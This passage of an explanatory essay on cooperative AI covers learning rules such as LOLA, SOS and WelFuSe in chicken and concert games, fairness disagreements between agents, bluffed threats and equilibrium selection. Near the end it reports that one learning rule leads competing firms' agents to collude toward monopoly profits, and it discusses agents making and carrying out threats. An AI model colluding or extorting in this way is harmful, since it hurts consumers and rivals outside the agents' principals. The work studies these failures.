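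SOS was meant to prevent this kind of arrogance, but it checks the shape term against the Look Ahead step, not the naive gradient. In this example the Look Ahead step is 30 − 1,200 eta. Once eta is above 0.025, the mistaken anticipation of the opponent's update makes this step favour going straight too, so SOS detects no conflict and keeps the whole shape term.

Hutter's exact versions of the rules did not regularly end in crashes. The first-order formula, by contrast, extends the other agent's current slope in a straight line, so with an eta of 0.1 agent 1 would predict that y rises from 0 to 3, which is impossible for a probability. But exact calculation does not always prevent crashes. In *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), two exact LOLA agents with an eta 250 times their alpha crashed in a version of chicken where a crash gives each side −100 and the other payoffs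 lie between −1 and 1.

### Two leaders and no follower

Levi and colleagues trace these crashes to the learning rules' objective. Many shaping methods approximate a Stackelberg leader's strategy. LOLA replaces the follower's best reply with one gradient step, and the Good Shepherd with many.

When both players act as leaders, neither plays the best reply the other expects. This does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma. In a version where each player chooses a mixture of tit-for-tat and constant defection, each leader wants the other to face tit-for-tat, so both choose it. In chicken, a leader goes straight expecting a payoff of 40, but two leaders each get −30. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the two leaders' strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium. In such games, a better approximation of the Stackelberg strategy can worsen the outcome, so more computing power won't necessarily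 solve the problem.

They propose the welfare equilibrium as a fix. Each player still assumes that the other will selfishly play a best reply, but chooses a strategy that maximises a welfare function instead of its own payoff. One option is the egalitarian function, which is the lower of the two payoffs.

With Hutter's payoffs, suppose a player swerves with probability x. If x is below 3/4, the other's best reply is to swerve, and the payoffs are

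player: 40 − 10x

other: 30x

The lower payoff is 30x and rises until x reaches 3/4. Above that point, the other player's best reply is to go straight, and the player's own payoff is zero or less. An egalitarian player therefore chooses 3/4. If both do, they play the mixed equilibrium and earn 22.5 each. They still crash in one game out of sixteen, and each earns 7.5 points less than if both always swerved.

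No single welfare function works in every game. In Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs for going to the same concert are 2 and 1, the egalitarian function can't choose between the concerts. Levi and colleagues instead minimise the difference between the payoffs, which gives each player 2/3. This is fair, but it is less than the 1 a player would get by giving in.

WelFuSe is an algorithm that learns which welfare function to use. It runs a batch of training episodes with different functions, then in the next batch makes more use of those that gave the agent itself higher final payoffs. Against a naive learner in chicken, WelFuSe learned to maximise its own payoff and won as often as plain LOLA. When two WelFuSe agents played each other, they dropped that objective and avoided the crash.

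### What the repair assumes

WelFuSe needs several episodes against the same opponent, with both agents starting afresh each time. Two principals could arrange this in a simulation, but a firm that is already competing can't undo its first crash. The agents also need to know each other's payoffs in comparable units. If one principal counted in cents and the other in dollars, the lower number might not belong to the principal who was worse off.

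Levi and colleagues suggest correcting for scale by measuring each player's shortfall from the leader's payoff as a fraction of the arrogance penalty, which removes the units. The arrogance penalty is the difference between what a leader expects and what it gets when both players lead, which is 70 points with Hutter's payoffs. To use this correction, the agent has to work out both players' Stackelberg strategies first, and a principal could still misreport the payoffs used in the calculation.

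Incentives are a further problem. Suppose two principals choose between an agent that commits to the selfish Stackelberg strategy and one that commits to the egalitarian strategy. With Hutter's payoffs, the principal on the left earns

| | Other is selfish | Other is egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | −30 | 22.5 |
| **Egalitarian** | −7.5 | 22.5 |

The egalitarian agent never does worse, so both principals sending it is an equilibrium. But it is a weak one. A principal who switches to the selfish agent loses nothing, while the other principal's payoff drops by 30. (In the tandem game the incentive is stronger, because the selfish choice is always worse than the egalitarian one.)

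Switching may even help if the other agent can still learn. Swerving is the best reply to an agent that goes straight in every episode, and WelFuSe selects whatever has brought it the most reward. Levi and colleagues' chicken experiments tested WelFuSe only against naive learners and itself, so they don't show how it performs against an agent that always goes straight.

### Different ideas of fairness

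Even principals who both want a fair outcome may disagree about what is fair. Symmetric chicken hides this problem, because every impartial welfare function treats the two sides alike. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
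| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the highest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Alternating between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, known as the Nash welfare. A principal could defend any of these three options.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the payoffs of agents that play this game repeatedly. The agents work much like learning tit-for-tat but use different welfare functions. Utilitarian agents maximise the total payoff, and inequity-averse agents maximise the total minus a penalty for unequal payoffs.

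| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each agent in the last pair keeps going to the concert that it considers right, and neither gets anything.

LOLA agents do not explicitly represent fairness, but they can fail in the same way. Pairs that trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, while agents from different training runs earned 1.30 and 0.70 with each other because their runs had settled on different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs did cooperate. Still, good results for agents that trained together may be weak evidence of how agents that two firms trained separately would perform with each other.

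Punishment can make disagreement over outcomes more damaging. In a version of the Coin Game where the efficient outcome favours one player, an agent treated some of its partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was only following a different impartial welfare function. This pairing scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is full cooperation by some accepted standard. When the two agents swapped welfare functions, they scored 0.92, probably because each was then following the one that favoured the other player.

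Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the agent notices that its partner is following a different welfare function, it picks again from its list before it considers punishment. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common.

But an agent that accepts both standards can be exploited. If the other agent insists on equality, they will end up with equality. Each principal therefore has a reason to shorten the list of standards its agent accepts, and if both do so, they may be back at zero.

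Stastny and colleagues also proved a limit on what flexible agents can earn when they disagree. Suppose the utilitarian agreement (4, 1) and the equal one (2, 2) are both equilibria, and player 1 follows the first while player 2 follows the second. Player 1 cannot earn more than 2, because otherwise it could gain by leaving the equal agreement, and likewise player 2 cannot earn more than 1, or it could gain by leaving the utilitarian one. Agents that exceed these payoffs when they disagree must be exploitable in at least one of the agreements. The limit of (2, 1) still leaves plenty of room to improve on (0, 0).

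### Different beliefs about threats

The principals may need to agree on more than a welfare function. Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) points out that many pairs of learning algorithms may maximise the same welfare function. If the principals choose their agents from different pairs, the agents can do badly together, so the principals also have to agree on the pair.

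The principals may also need to agree on what their agents believe at the start. Clifton gives the example of a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the other side carried out the threat. The target should give in if it thinks the probability that the threat is genuine is above 20%. Now suppose the target puts this probability at 10%, but the threatener believes that the target puts it at 50%. A threatener that can commit to carrying out the threat will make it, expecting the target to give in. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

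The disaster would not happen if both sides used the same probability and knew it. If that probability were below 20%, the threatener would expect a refusal and make no threat. If it were above 20%, the target would give in, so the extortion would succeed.

Transparency could remove some of this uncertainty. Hutter's agents had full access to each other's parameters, so none of them could bluff. They still competed over who would yield, which suggests that sharing information resolves the agents' uncertainty about each other but not their conflict of interest.

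Clifton suggests that principals who can't coordinate on whole algorithms could at least agree on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, such as a common formula for estimating probabilities from data that both sides can see. Averaging the agents' stated beliefs would not work, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

### Learning rules that favour one equilibrium

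A learning rule can also do the selecting itself. In October 2026, Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, proved which equilibria survive under one family of rules. They built on *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), which treated single-round games and asked how players might steer the outcome by tuning their own learning. The newer rule also covers games with memory and works in four steps:

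1. Each agent holds a belief about the other's policy, plays close to a best reply and keeps its policy fixed for a long period.
2. It then sometimes tests the belief against what it observed.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but with a small probability it draws a new one anyway.

The probability in the last step is

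xi^f(V)

where xi is a number between 0 and 1, V is the payoff the agent expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. A satisfied agent therefore explores less. With an xi of 0.01, an agent explores 1% of the time if f(V) is 1 and 0.01% of the time if f(V) is 2.

As xi approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time in the approximate equilibria where the lower of the two f(V) values is as high as possible. An equilibrium breaks down when an agent explores, and the less satisfied agent is more likely to explore, so equilibria last longest when that agent is as satisfied as possible.

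If the theorem's conditions hold and both agents use the same f, the rule should avoid the unequal equilibria in chicken. In the single-round game, the worse-off player gets 0 in either of those equilibria and 22.5 in the mixed one, so the rule selects the mixed one. With enough memory and patience, both agents swerving can also be an equilibrium. This gives each player 30, the highest possible payoff for the worse-off player. Wang and Wu proved that longer memory never lowers the worse-off player's payoff in the selected equilibrium.

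This kind of selection isn't good for everyone. Wang and Wu found that when the rule is applied to repeated competition between firms that choose how much to produce, it leads to collusion if the firms are patient, remember enough and can observe each other accurately. No one has to program the agents to maximise joint profit for this to happen. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

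Principals who choose independently face a difficulty because each also chooses its own agent's f. A lower f makes an agent harder to satisfy, so the selection favours that agent. Suppose that f(V) is the payoff per round plus 40 for both agents in single-round chicken. The lower of the two agents' values is 62.5 in the mixed equilibrium and 40 in the unequal ones, so the mixed equilibrium is selected. If principal 1 halves its agent's f, the lower value drops to 31.25 in the mixed equilibrium but remains 40 in the equilibrium that favours principal 1, which is now selected. Principal 1 then earns 40 instead of 22.5, and principal 2 earns 0.

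Principal 2 can respond by halving f as well, which restores the mixed equilibrium. If f has a lower limit, both principals will probably choose it and earn 22.5 each. That would be tolerable in theory, where exploration is vanishingly rare. In practice, agents that are harder to satisfy explore more, so they would spend more time away from any equilibrium.

A principal can also refuse to use the rule and send an agent that always goes straight. The other agent will reject beliefs that don't fit this behaviour, reach the correct one and swerve, so the stubborn agent earns close to 40. Principals can therefore use the rule to carry out an agreement to treat both sides equally, but it gives neither of them a reason to keep that agreement. They must also coordinate when their agents' learning periods begin and end and, in games with memory, restart play repeatedly. Rivals who choose their agents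 independently have no obvious way to arrange this.
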